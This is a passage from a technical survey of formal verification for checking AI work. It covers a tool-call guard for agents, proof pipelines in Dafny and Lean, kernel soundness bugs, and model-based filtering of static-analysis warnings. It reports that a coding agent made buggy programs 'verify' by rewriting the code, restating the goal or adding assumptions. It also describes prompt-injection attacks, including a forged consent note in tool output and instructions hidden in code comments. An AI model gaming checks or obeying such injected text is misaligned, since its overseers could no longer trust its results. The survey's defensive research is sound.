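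LeanGuard allows a call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no error occurs while evaluating the rules. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program making this decision follows the formal meaning of the policy for every possible history of events. LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events, so it ignores a malicious note in a tool's output claiming that the customer has already agreed.

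On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and guarded agents carried out none. The proof implies that guarded agents will carry out no forbidden calls as long as every call passes through the checker. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% when it explained its refusals, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a separate security test, the guard cut the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy in that test let agents read data but not change it.

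The guarantee covers the Lean policy, which includes only the parts of the written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. A model judge reading the written policy still flagged 6.5% of guarded τ²-bench episodes, compared with 9.7% of unguarded ones. The researchers audited 88 of the flagged episodes and found that some flags were the judge's mistakes, while others involved requirements missing from the Lean policy or incorrect records of the customer's consent. In these tests a model produced the consent records from the conversation, so some of the evidence still came from an unverified translation.

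### Proving the wrong statement

The argument for putting a translator in front of a sound checker is that the checker's guarantee still holds. A proof that the checker accepts establishes the formula, no matter what produced the formula. Any remaining error must be in the translation or the facts, which people can read, test and correct, while a judge's opinion gives them much less to inspect.

A checker's guarantee covers only the translated statement. This matters most when the translator is also trying to obtain a proof, as Lahiri (2026) demonstrates in *Neuro-Formal Verification*. He gave a coding agent small Python programs and asked for versions that Dafny could verify. With no restrictions on what it could change, the agent "proved" 98% of both the correct and the buggy programs. Dafny accepted these proofs, but they were about something other than the original problem. In 57% of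 the proofs for buggy programs, the agent had rewritten the code. In 35% it had restated the goal using helper functions it invented, and in the other 8% it had assumed what it needed.

Lahiri proposes a workflow with five stages:

1. Formalise what the developer wants and what the surrounding software does.
2. Translate the program into the verifier's language.
3. Translate the specification.
4. Search for a proof, which the verifier checks.
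5. Explain the proof in terms of the original program.

Only the fourth stage has a formal guarantee, and Lahiri writes that the workflow "should not be construed as end-to-end formal verification". To stop the agent from adjusting the problem to suit the proof, his pipeline makes the agent write the library definitions and input assumptions before it receives the goal, then freezes these and the translated program. Every line of the translation must either quote the Python line it came from or be labeled as an addition.

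The experiment covered 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones. The pipeline, using GPT-5.6 Sol, reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 and was right on 118 of those (92%). A model judge gave a verdict on every program and was right 72% of the time.

However, a smaller share of the judge's acceptances were wrong. The judge accepted 47 correct programs and 2 buggy ones (4% wrong), while the part of the pipeline that looks for proofs of correctness accepted 72 correct and 5 buggy (6% wrong). The proofs' advantage was that they cleared more correct programs and left something to inspect.

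Lahiri traced the causes of all 11 wrong verdicts from the proof and refutation searches. Ten involved assumptions about which inputs the program must handle. For example, two proofs assumed that a list held only whole numbers, but the bug appeared on other numbers. The eleventh involved a program that should return the largest item in a list but adds 1 to it. When the model wrote a formal definition of Python's `max` function, it copied the program's faulty code, so the specification contained the same bug and the program satisfied it. The safeguards also depend on a capable model. With GPT-5 mini, the same pipeline "proved" 38 of the 103 buggy programs correct.

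### Comparing independent translations

One defence is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how AWS's policy-checking tool does this. Three models separately translate the answer into logic, and a solver tests whether the translations support the same claim. By default, the tool gives a verdict only if all three do.

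The results below are for 1,131 valid answers, which follow from the policy, and 558 that do not.

| Method | Valid answers confirmed | Other answers wrongly confirmed | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that all agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three model judges that all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% |

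An and colleagues define soundness as 1 − *r*, where *r* is the number of wrong confirmations divided by the number of all decisions. This is much weaker than soundness in logic, which allows no exceptions, and a tool that never confirmed anything would score 100%. When the tool required translations to agree, 5.6% of the answers it confirmed were wrong, compared with 7.8% when it used one translation. Requiring agreement made confirmations somewhat more reliable, but mainly made them rarer. The tool failed to confirm 85% of the valid answers, which a pipeline would have to reject or settle some other way.

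Translators can also agree because they share a mistaken starting point. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Two Claude models wrongly judged that the policy supports this answer. The solver found that the visitor can get in by buying $15 of credit for $9, which brings the total, including a 10% tax, to $35.34. Solvers are good at this sort of search, which judges often get wrong.

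But the result depends on one phrase in the policy, which applies the tax to "the final expense". The formal version taxes the $32.13 that the visitor spends. If the park meant the $38.13 admission fee, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The three models all translate the chatbot's answer using the same formal policy, so checking whether they agree could not reveal a mistake in that policy.

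Sometimes there is no single correct translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which also compares translations from several models, removed 48% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates requirements for medical devices repeatedly and uses disagreement between the translations to find ambiguous requirements, which their authors can then rewrite.

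### How often translations are wrong, and what simple checks catch

The checks that take the least compute look only at a formula's form. A type check rejects a formula that compares a date with a price. Another check looks for free variables, which the formula never introduces. For example, *x* is free in "*x* is a student" if no "for every *x*" or "for some *x*" comes before it.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured how many wrong translations get past checks of this kind. Three small language models produced 3,000 translations of deliberately complicated sentences. Of these, 692 matched the reference translation, allowing for differences in naming, 1,288 were malformed, and 1,020 were well-formed but wrong. Checking the form therefore caught a little over half of the bad translations. On three benchmarks with simpler sentences, between 66% and 74% of the translations were right.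 The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so current frontier models would probably do better.

Malformed output is comparatively easy to fix. In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated models' written reasoning into the logic programming language Prolog. Initially, 20.1% of their cases failed because of syntax errors, but three rounds of feedback brought this close to zero. A program that runs can still misrepresent the text, so their system also compares two translations of each step, one made directly and one made from a stricter restatement meant to expose hidden assumptions.

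Clark and Katz try to avoid shared errors by getting the second translation from a hand-built grammar of English instead of another model. The grammar generates the possible readings of a sentence, and Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. This check agreed with the reference on at least 99.7% of the models' translations in each of four benchmarks. It wrongly accepted ten translations of the complicated sentences, and in each case the sentence was ambiguous. In five of the ten, the accepted reading was one people would rarely intend, such as taking "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P.

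Requiring certified translations again reduces coverage. When Clark and Katz required one for every premise and for the question, every answer they obtained was correct, but they could answer only 26% of questions on one benchmark, 57% on another and 70% on a third. These benchmarks use restricted English, and the method needed separate conversion rules for each domain. An ordinary company policy would probably be harder to translate.

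### Translating back, reviewing and testing

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett use a model to translate a legal rule into a formula, translate the formula back into English, and formalise that English again. A formal tool then compares the two formulas. The researchers tested this on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that failed the comparison drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, according to an automated measure of whether one text implies another.

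The comparison can miss an error in the first translation. In the Paris example, "check-in ≥ arrival" would be translated into "the stay starts on or after the day of arrival" and then back into "check-in ≥ arrival". The two formulas would match even though both are wrong. When Clark and Katz tested a similar round trip on ProofWriter, a reasoning benchmark, it accepted 90% of correct formulas but rejected only 22% of those they had deliberately altered. The English version is more useful if someone compares it with the original instruction.

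People can do that comparison, but they need something readable. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people reviewing changes to cloud access policies. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time without the researchers' tool and 93% with it. The tool works out formally which requests a policy allows and has a language model simplify the description. It then measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one, and shows the exact one if the match is too poor. Without this check, a reviewer could approve a bad policy because of a fluent but inaccurate summary.

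Testing a specification needs even less knowledge of logic. One basic test is whether the assumptions contradict each other, since contradictory assumptions would let a verifier prove anything. AWS's tool also uses a solver to generate scenarios from the formal policy, and a person says whether each scenario matches the policy's intent. For the Paris trip, a solver could show that the formula accepts a flight that lands on 16 March with a hotel stay that starts on 18 March. The user would see the problem without reading the formula.

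## Making sure the checker itself can be trusted

When a checker reports that a formal statement holds, the report is only as reliable as the checker's trusted base. Lean, the language that LeanGuard uses for its policies, keeps this base small. It has four main parts:

- the kernel, a small program that checks every step of every proof
- the axioms, which a proof may use without proving them
- the statement of the theorem, including all the definitions it uses
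- the compiler, runtime system and hardware that run the kernel.

If all four parts are in order and the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the person or AI system that found it was careless or dishonest. Using a tool that searches for its own proofs usually means trusting much more code, because a mistake anywhere in the search can produce a wrong verdict. Many of the program verifiers in Beyer and Strejček's competition work this way.

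### Four questions about 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of it on 20 November 2026. He produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review. The communities applied four criteria from the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that had appeared eight days before the proof:

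1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The library compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid.

Computers can settle the last three. The first concerns the translation gap, so it needs people.

### What people had to read

Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Under this definition, every complex number *s* where the zeta function ζ(*s*) equals 0 must have a real part of ½, except for the negative even numbers and the number 1.

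Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each exclusion does. ζ is zero at every negative even number, so the statement would be false without the first exclusion. The statement also excludes 1 because ζ has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib sets ζ(1) to about −0.977. An early formal version lacked this exclusion until the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been false wherever the other zeros lie.

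The five theorems in Alpöge's release together take only about twenty lines to state. Other results need far more reading. According to a Xena Project post, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions, and calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

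That evidence can rule out only mistakes that make the theorem false. The classification lists every finite simple group, so if a faulty definition left one off the list, no valid proof could exist. Similarly, the post gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows the numbers to be zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice. But if a definition in the classification let in too much, the theorem would be easier to prove, and every checker would accept the result without exposing the mistake.

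Sometimes the code leaves out the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 AI-written mathematics papers with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar problem on its own website. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but thirteen statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

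### What computers checked

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definitions the statement relies on.

Compiling a library is mechanical, but outsiders may lack the hardware to compile a large one. The Xena Project author's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but a check run there depends on a computer that the proof's producer controls. By contrast, dozens of people compiled the library for the Riemann hypothesis and obtained the same exported proof.

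To check that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that imports nothing but Mathlib. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The table shows what Sutherland had recorded about the proof's validity by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

| Checker | Written in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
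| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the full exported proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | Lean | Accepted the full exported proof in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all modules, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Lean and Rust | Declined, because they did not support one definition in the proof |

The older versions' result is "undecided", not a rejection. By the next day con-ron had also accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so a model from the company that produced the proof also helped check it. This matters little, because he published the files and commands, and anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main checks.

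### Axioms and compiled code

A single command lists the axioms a Lean theorem depends on. Sutherland found that the five theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians group related objects and treat each group as a single object. The third lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection.

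People still have to decide whether to accept these axioms and Lean's rules. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory extended with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (extremely large infinite sets) is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that the two systems also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone who trusts the extended set theory on such questions can therefore trust Lean's logic on them too. Some trust in the axioms is unavoidable, because neither system can prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

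Authors can add their own axioms, and an unfinished proof also appears as an axiom in Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses. Rute (2025), writing on Lean's discussion forum, accepts that a proof might assume an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he warns that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

An extra axiom also appears when a proof relies on compiled code. Lean can settle a calculation by running a compiled program and accepting the answer. This is often much faster than having the kernel work through it, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a fault that could make such proofs unsound, which it had found while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fault lay outside the kernel. Lean's editor put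 its usual check marks beside a bogus proof, but the list of axioms included the extra one. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and completed the repair within five days.

Alpöge's library uses Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with this fault. The fault doesn't affect the proof, because the three axioms in Sutherland's list show that no step relies on compiled code.

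The list of axioms can also change when the proof does not. Artificial Wasteland ran a one-line theorem through successive Lean releases and found that version 4.36.0 added the choice axiom to the theorem's list, because that version filled in one step differently. An auditor who compares lists should therefore record which Lean version produced each one.

### Bugs in the kernels

For many years, people found very few bugs that could make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike of such bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner works on Lean and created con-leche.

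Two of these bugs led to emergency releases in July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect the procedure that Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs, but the second did, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

The second bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers, on 25 July. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel omitted one check, the old nanoda omitted a different one, and the proof relied on both omissions. The kernel's bug was also in lean4lean, because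 its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that had got past a kernel. He would rather have smaller kernels. Systems such as HOL Light derive features like recursive data types from a few basic rules, while Lean builds them into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was.

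His argument for small kernels is persuasive, but the evidence against independent checkers is weaker than it looked when he wrote. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used a specialised AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. An up-to-date nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz proof.

So far, this problem seems to come from people using AI to look for bugs. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is one expert's observation, and a successful exploit might go unnoticed. But agents often have easier ways to cheat, such as changing the program or the goal, as Lahiri's agent did.

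### Checkers with proofs of their own

One response to the bugs was to encourage more checkers. Lean's developers run a public collection of checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 by early December. Breitner considers formally verified checkers the real remedy, because each comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes two checkers of this kind. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets each Lean statement as a set and each proof of that statement as a member of the set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This covers Lean's logic as well as con-leche's own code, but it assumes that set theory is consistent.

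Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime system, which can also have bugs. For example, fuzzing (testing with automatically generated inputs) exposed a memory error in the runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have exactly the same bug, so running both versions gives good protection against compiler bugs.

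This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. However, the Lean Kernel Arena includes con-leche's code among its test cases, and most of the other checkers accept it too.

### When independent checkers fail together

If two checkers each missed one bad proof in a thousand and their errors were independent, they would both miss only one bad proof in a million. But checkers can share errors, as model judges do. The most obvious cause is copied code, as with lean4lean. Some of the Arena's 36 checkers also appear to be variants of one another, so they provide less evidence than 36 independent checkers would.

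Even separate programs can make the same mistake. In the Lean Kernel Arena's results from late November, nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one of 97 invalid test proofs. Six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof, although they were written in five different programming languages. None of the nine appears in the table of checks on the Riemann hypothesis. That is reassuring, but the tests mostly cover mistakes people already know about.

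The one-in-a-million calculation also fails if someone can choose the proof. Kumar's proof needed only one bug in each of the two checkers and a way to use both at once, so the checkers didn't have to share a bug. An attacker can study the checkers and keep trying until a proof passes them all, so a low error rate on ordinary proofs offers limited protection.

Finally, all the checkers apply the same rules to the same exported file, so a flaw in Lean's logic could go undetected by every checker that lacks a proof like con-leche's.

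### A procedure for AI-written proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For both, it recommends a tool called comparator, which automates much of the procedure below.

1. **Fix the statement first.** Someone other than the producer writes the theorem in a separate file that imports only trusted libraries, with a placeholder where the proof should go. Reading the statement in the producer's own files is not enough, because Lean code can change what the notation means.
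2. **List the permitted axioms.** In the example on Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator's settings permit only the three standard ones. Anyone who wants to allow another has to add it by name.
3. **Limit what the producer can add.** Building a Lean library can run any code its author included, so comparator does this in a sandbox. It then exports the proof as plain data and checks it outside the sandbox, where the producer's code cannot interfere.
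4. **Run several different checkers.** They should be up to date, since the version of nanoda that accepted Kumar's false proof had a bug of its own that newer versions had already fixed. Ideally they should also differ in code, programming language and authorship. If a checker declines a proof, it has given no evidence either way. If one rejects a proof that another accepts, at least one of them is wrong, and someone should find out which before relying on the result.

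The last step is now fairly easy for proofs of ordinary size. Lean 4.35 includes a single command that runs the official kernel and four others, although de Moura warns that the current approach does not scale to the largest libraries.

Many other tools don't produce a proof that a second checker could examine. Dafny, for example, normally accepts Z3's answer without one. Developers who build a pipeline on Dafny therefore have to trust Z3 itself, but they can still lock the specification in advance and stop the model from adding assumptions.

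## Sorting static-analysis warnings: who makes the final decision

Static analysers for large programs raise many more warnings than there are bugs. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 warnings about the advertising software of the Chinese company Tencent. Reviewers had found that 328 (76%) were false alarms. The share would exceed 90% if it included the warnings that the researchers excluded because the surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable. Each warning took 10 to 20 minutes to review, which is an obvious reason to have an AI model dismiss the false ones.

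Confirming a warning and dismissing it require different evidence. One execution that triggers the error confirms a bug, and a model can propose an input for anyone to try. Dismissing the warning means claiming that no execution can trigger the error. A model can argue for this claim, but passing tests cannot prove it. Dismissing a warning about a real bug is a false acceptance, and people rarely discover the mistake because they don't usually recheck dismissed warnings.

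### Letting a model dismiss warnings

In the most common design, a model receives each warning with the surrounding code and the path the data takes through the program. The model labels the warning real or false, and the pipeline hides warnings labeled false.

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) tested ten models this way on warnings from the analyser CodeQL, with a checklist for each type of weakness. On 58 warnings from seven open-source Java projects, GPT-5 dismissed 32 of the 35 false alarms and none of the 23 real vulnerabilities. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (Agrawal and Ahi, 2025) combined the analyser Semgrep with a small fine-tuned model, and false alarms across 25 code repositories fell from 225 to 20.

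These gains matter only if the model isn't also dismissing real bugs. ZeroFalse measured this, but its figures are easy to misread. Its "recall" is the share of false alarms that the model dismissed, and its "precision" is the share of dismissals that were right, so neither is the share of real bugs lost. For example, gpt-oss-20b had a precision of 87% on the open-source projects. That works out to five real vulnerabilities among 38 dismissals, so the model lost 22% of the 23 real vulnerabilities.

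The 58 warnings are also a weak test. Two of the seven projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the vulnerabilities. A rule that dismissed every warning from those two projects and kept the rest would have beaten eight of the ten models on the study's combined score. Some labels may be wrong too. The researchers compared each warning with the fix for a known vulnerability, so a warning about an undiscovered bug would count as a false alarm. *SastBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, describes its own false findings as only "mostly" false.

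SAST-Genius reports finding 100% of real vulnerabilities, but the reference list contained 170 vulnerabilities, the same number the system found, so the figure is informative only if the list was complete. Agrawal and Ahi recommend automatically suppressing every warning the model classifies as false. They also warn that an attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the model to dismiss a real vulnerability.

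Other studies show the losses more clearly. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) and *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) both used the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs with planted vulnerabilities. Du and colleagues used the Tencent warnings.

| Study | False alarms | Real bugs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ameen and colleagues | Fell from 560 to 64 | About 40 of 1,270 (3%) |
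| Xiong and Zhang, best agent | Share of harmless programs flagged fell from 92% to 6.3% | 314 of 1,411 (22%) |
| Du and colleagues, best method | 94–98% removed, depending on the model | 12–25% of 105 |

QASecClaw keeps a warning if the model times out or returns a malformed answer, but this does not protect against wrong answers.

Results can also vary a lot between models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li and Pei, 2025) describes BugLens, which guides a model through the steps of a program analysis. With OpenAI's o3-mini, BugLens kept all 24 real bugs among 251 warnings about Linux drivers. On a subset with 22 real bugs, it wrongly dismissed 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed four of the 24 in an earlier review.

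### A guard that looks sufficient

One bug that both a model-based filter and human reviewers overlooked was in an Android audio driver. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, use it to introduce EVIDENT, a system in which a sound analyser makes the decision to dismiss. The code, slightly simplified, is:

```
long v = user_value;         // 64 bits, chosen by the user
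if (v > 16) return ERROR;
int n = v;                   // keeps only the lowest 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = new_value[i]; // items has positions 0 to 15
```

The analyser correctly warned that the last line could write outside the list. The warning looks like a false alarm because the second line rejects anything above 16 and the loop stops before it reaches `n`. But a user can supply −4,294,967,279, which passes the check because it is less than 16. Its lowest 32 bits, read as a number, are 17, so the loop runs up to position 16 and writes past the end of the list.

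A sufficiently precise analyser would catch this by tracking every possible value of `v`. But precise analysis of a whole kernel driver, with all the kernel code it depends on, takes too long. Analysing the last line alone would be quick, but would miss checks elsewhere that make many such lines safe.

In EVIDENT, a model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up just enough of the kernel to run the relevant code, and the analyser examines the harness. This creates a translation gap, because the model could make the same mistake in the harness that it would have made as a judge. If it assumed that users only send values from 0 to 16 and wrote that range into the harness, the analyser would correctly prove the harness safe, but the real driver would still have the bug.

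### How EVIDENT reaches a decision

EVIDENT starts with the original analyser's report, which lists the untrusted input, the line where the error could occur, the points the data passes through between them, and the chain of function calls. The model cannot change this report. The process then has four stages.

1. **Build the harness.** The model chooses where in the chain of calls to start, then creates the objects that the driver expects and connects them. Starting close to the reported line requires less setup but skips checks made by earlier functions. This can make a false alarm look real, but it cannot hide a bug, because the analysis then covers more inputs than the real program would let through.
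2. **Leave the inputs open.** The model marks which numbers are inputs but doesn't choose their values. Each input can take any value its C type allows, so `v` covers the full range of a 64-bit number, including the negative values that cause the bug.
3. **Validate the harness.** EVIDENT runs the three checks in the table below. If one fails, the model gets the result and can try to repair the harness.
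4. **Analyse it.** Eva, the value analysis in Frama-C, computes a range that covers every value each variable could take. Frama-C is one of the two analysers that passed NIST's soundness test.

| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | Does every input still have its full range when the driver code starts? | The model's setup code exits early if an index is too large |
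| Sink reachability | Does the analysis reach the reported line? | The model builds an object with the wrong layout, and the analysis stops at an invalid memory access |
| Path reachability | Does the analysis skip a reported point but still reach a later one? | The model leaves a function pointer empty, and the driver takes a fallback route |

The two reachability checks are needed because Eva also raises no alarm for code it never analysed. In the wrong-layout example, Eva finished normally and raised no alarm at the reported line, but only because its analysis had stopped before reaching that line.

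EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the harness passes validation and Eva rules out the reported error. If Eva can't rule it out, or the model can't produce a valid harness, the warning stays on the list for a person to review.

### Results on 200 kernel warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with BugLens and with Codex, which could search the full kernel source. They also ran a second version of the Codex test, in which they instructed it in the prompt to prioritize not missing bugs. All the systems in this table used GPT-5.5. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

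| Method | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Dismissing every warning | 160 | 40 | 80.0% |

The instruction to be careful was worth adding, since with it Codex kept seven more real bugs and correctly dismissed only one fewer false alarm. But Codex still dismissed more than a quarter of the real bugs.

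With three other models, EVIDENT also dismissed no real bugs, while dismissing 98 false alarms with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94 with GLM-5.1 and 78 with GPT-5.4 mini. The weaker models mostly failed by not producing a valid harness, which left warnings unresolved instead of wrongly dismissed. EVIDENT left 47 warnings unresolved with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with one with GPT-5.5. In Lahiri's Dafny experiment, by contrast, switching to a weaker model led the pipeline to "prove" many buggy programs correct.

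GPT-5.4 mini dismissed far more false alarms through EVIDENT than through BugLens, where it dismissed only 28. In one case, a driver copied up to 18 pairs of values into two 18-position arrays. As a judge in BugLens, the model identified the need to compare the limit with the size of the arrays, but it never looked up the two numbers and kept the warning. In EVIDENT, the same model only had to build a working harness. The compiler filled in both numbers, and Eva showed that the code was safe.

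The comparison with BugLens has some limitations because Li and colleagues tested a modified version, using different labels from those in its own paper. Their labels record only whether an error can occur, so they turned off the part of BugLens that judges whether the error would affect security. Codex ran without this kind of change and lost even more bugs.

### Why accuracy misleads here

EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy in the table, and dismissing every warning has the highest. The same thing happened at Tencent, where a model called LineVul reached 76% accuracy by labeling every warning false. Claude Opus 4, prompted to reason step by step, kept 94% of the real bugs in the same data but was only 42% accurate.

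Accuracy counts a missed bug and an unnecessary review as equally bad. When most warnings are false, a filter can therefore score well by dismissing nearly all of them. Evaluations should report the two errors separately so that people can decide how many unnecessary reviews they would accept to catch one more bug.

BugLens left 59 warnings for people to review, compared with EVIDENT's 98. At Tencent's 10 to 20 minutes per review, BugLens would save 6.5 to 13 hours over EVIDENT. But it also hid 14 real bugs, so it would save less than an hour of review per hidden bug. That is a poor trade in a kernel driver, where one bug can let an attacker take over a device.

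The trade-off improves when real bugs are rarer. If only 1% of warnings were real and both systems kept the same error rates, BugLens would save about 45 reviews, or 7.5 to 15 hours, for each bug it lost. A team looking for minor faults might reasonably accept that.

### Which restrictions on the model mattered

Li and colleagues also removed parts of EVIDENT to see what each contributed. All four versions used GPT-5.5.

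| Version | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses input values, no validation | 116 | 9 |
| Inputs at full range, no validation | 99 | 1 |
| Inputs at full range, validation, model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| Full system | 102 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from the rule about inputs. When the model could choose the input values, it picked ranges that were too narrow, which accounted for eight of the nine lost bugs. The narrow ranges also made more false alarms look safe, so this version dismissed more warnings than the other three. Someone who compared the versions only by how many false alarms they removed would have chosen this one, even though it was the worst.

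Validation kept one more bug from being missed. It also gave the model feedback for repairing faulty harnesses, and the number of unresolved warnings fell from five to one.

In the version where the model made the final decision, it received the same harnesses and Eva results as the full system, along with the kernel source. It missed four real bugs that Eva had flagged, three because it made mistakes about how C handles integers and one because it judged the operation safe. It also dismissed fewer false alarms than Eva did.

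With only 40 bugs, some of these differences could be due to chance. If two equally good versions differed on four bugs, the same version would do worse on all four about one time in eight. For nine bugs, the chance would be about one in 256. The evidence for keeping inputs at full range is therefore much stronger than the evidence for validation or for giving Eva the final decision, although the individual cases show how the model went wrong.

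A designer who still wants to use the model's output could let it flag a dismissal for human review, but not dismiss warnings itself. A mistaken flag would then, at worst, cause an unnecessary review.

### How much zero out of 40 proves

EVIDENT lost none of the 40 bugs in the sample, which is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence. That limit is well below the 28–45% of bugs that BugLens and Codex lost with GPT-5.5, but the result doesn't prove that EVIDENT never hides a bug. The runs with other models don't lower the limit much, because they used the same 40 bugs.

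The 7% bound also holds only if the bugs are a random sample of those EVIDENT would process in use, and they are not. One analyser, Suture, found 39 of the 40, all in the audio drivers and the drivers for I2C, a common hardware connection. The other analyser, based on CodeQL, contributed 74 warnings but only one real bug. The test therefore shows very little about whether EVIDENT would keep real bugs found by other analysers or in other kinds of software.

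Li and colleagues developed the validation checks on the same 200 warnings used in the main tests, with harnesses from a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They finalized the checks before the main tests and didn't adjust them for the four models tested, but the checks might still work less well on new warnings. The version without validation gives some idea of how much this matters, since it lost only one of 40 bugs, though by the same calculation as before, its loss rate could be as high as 11%.

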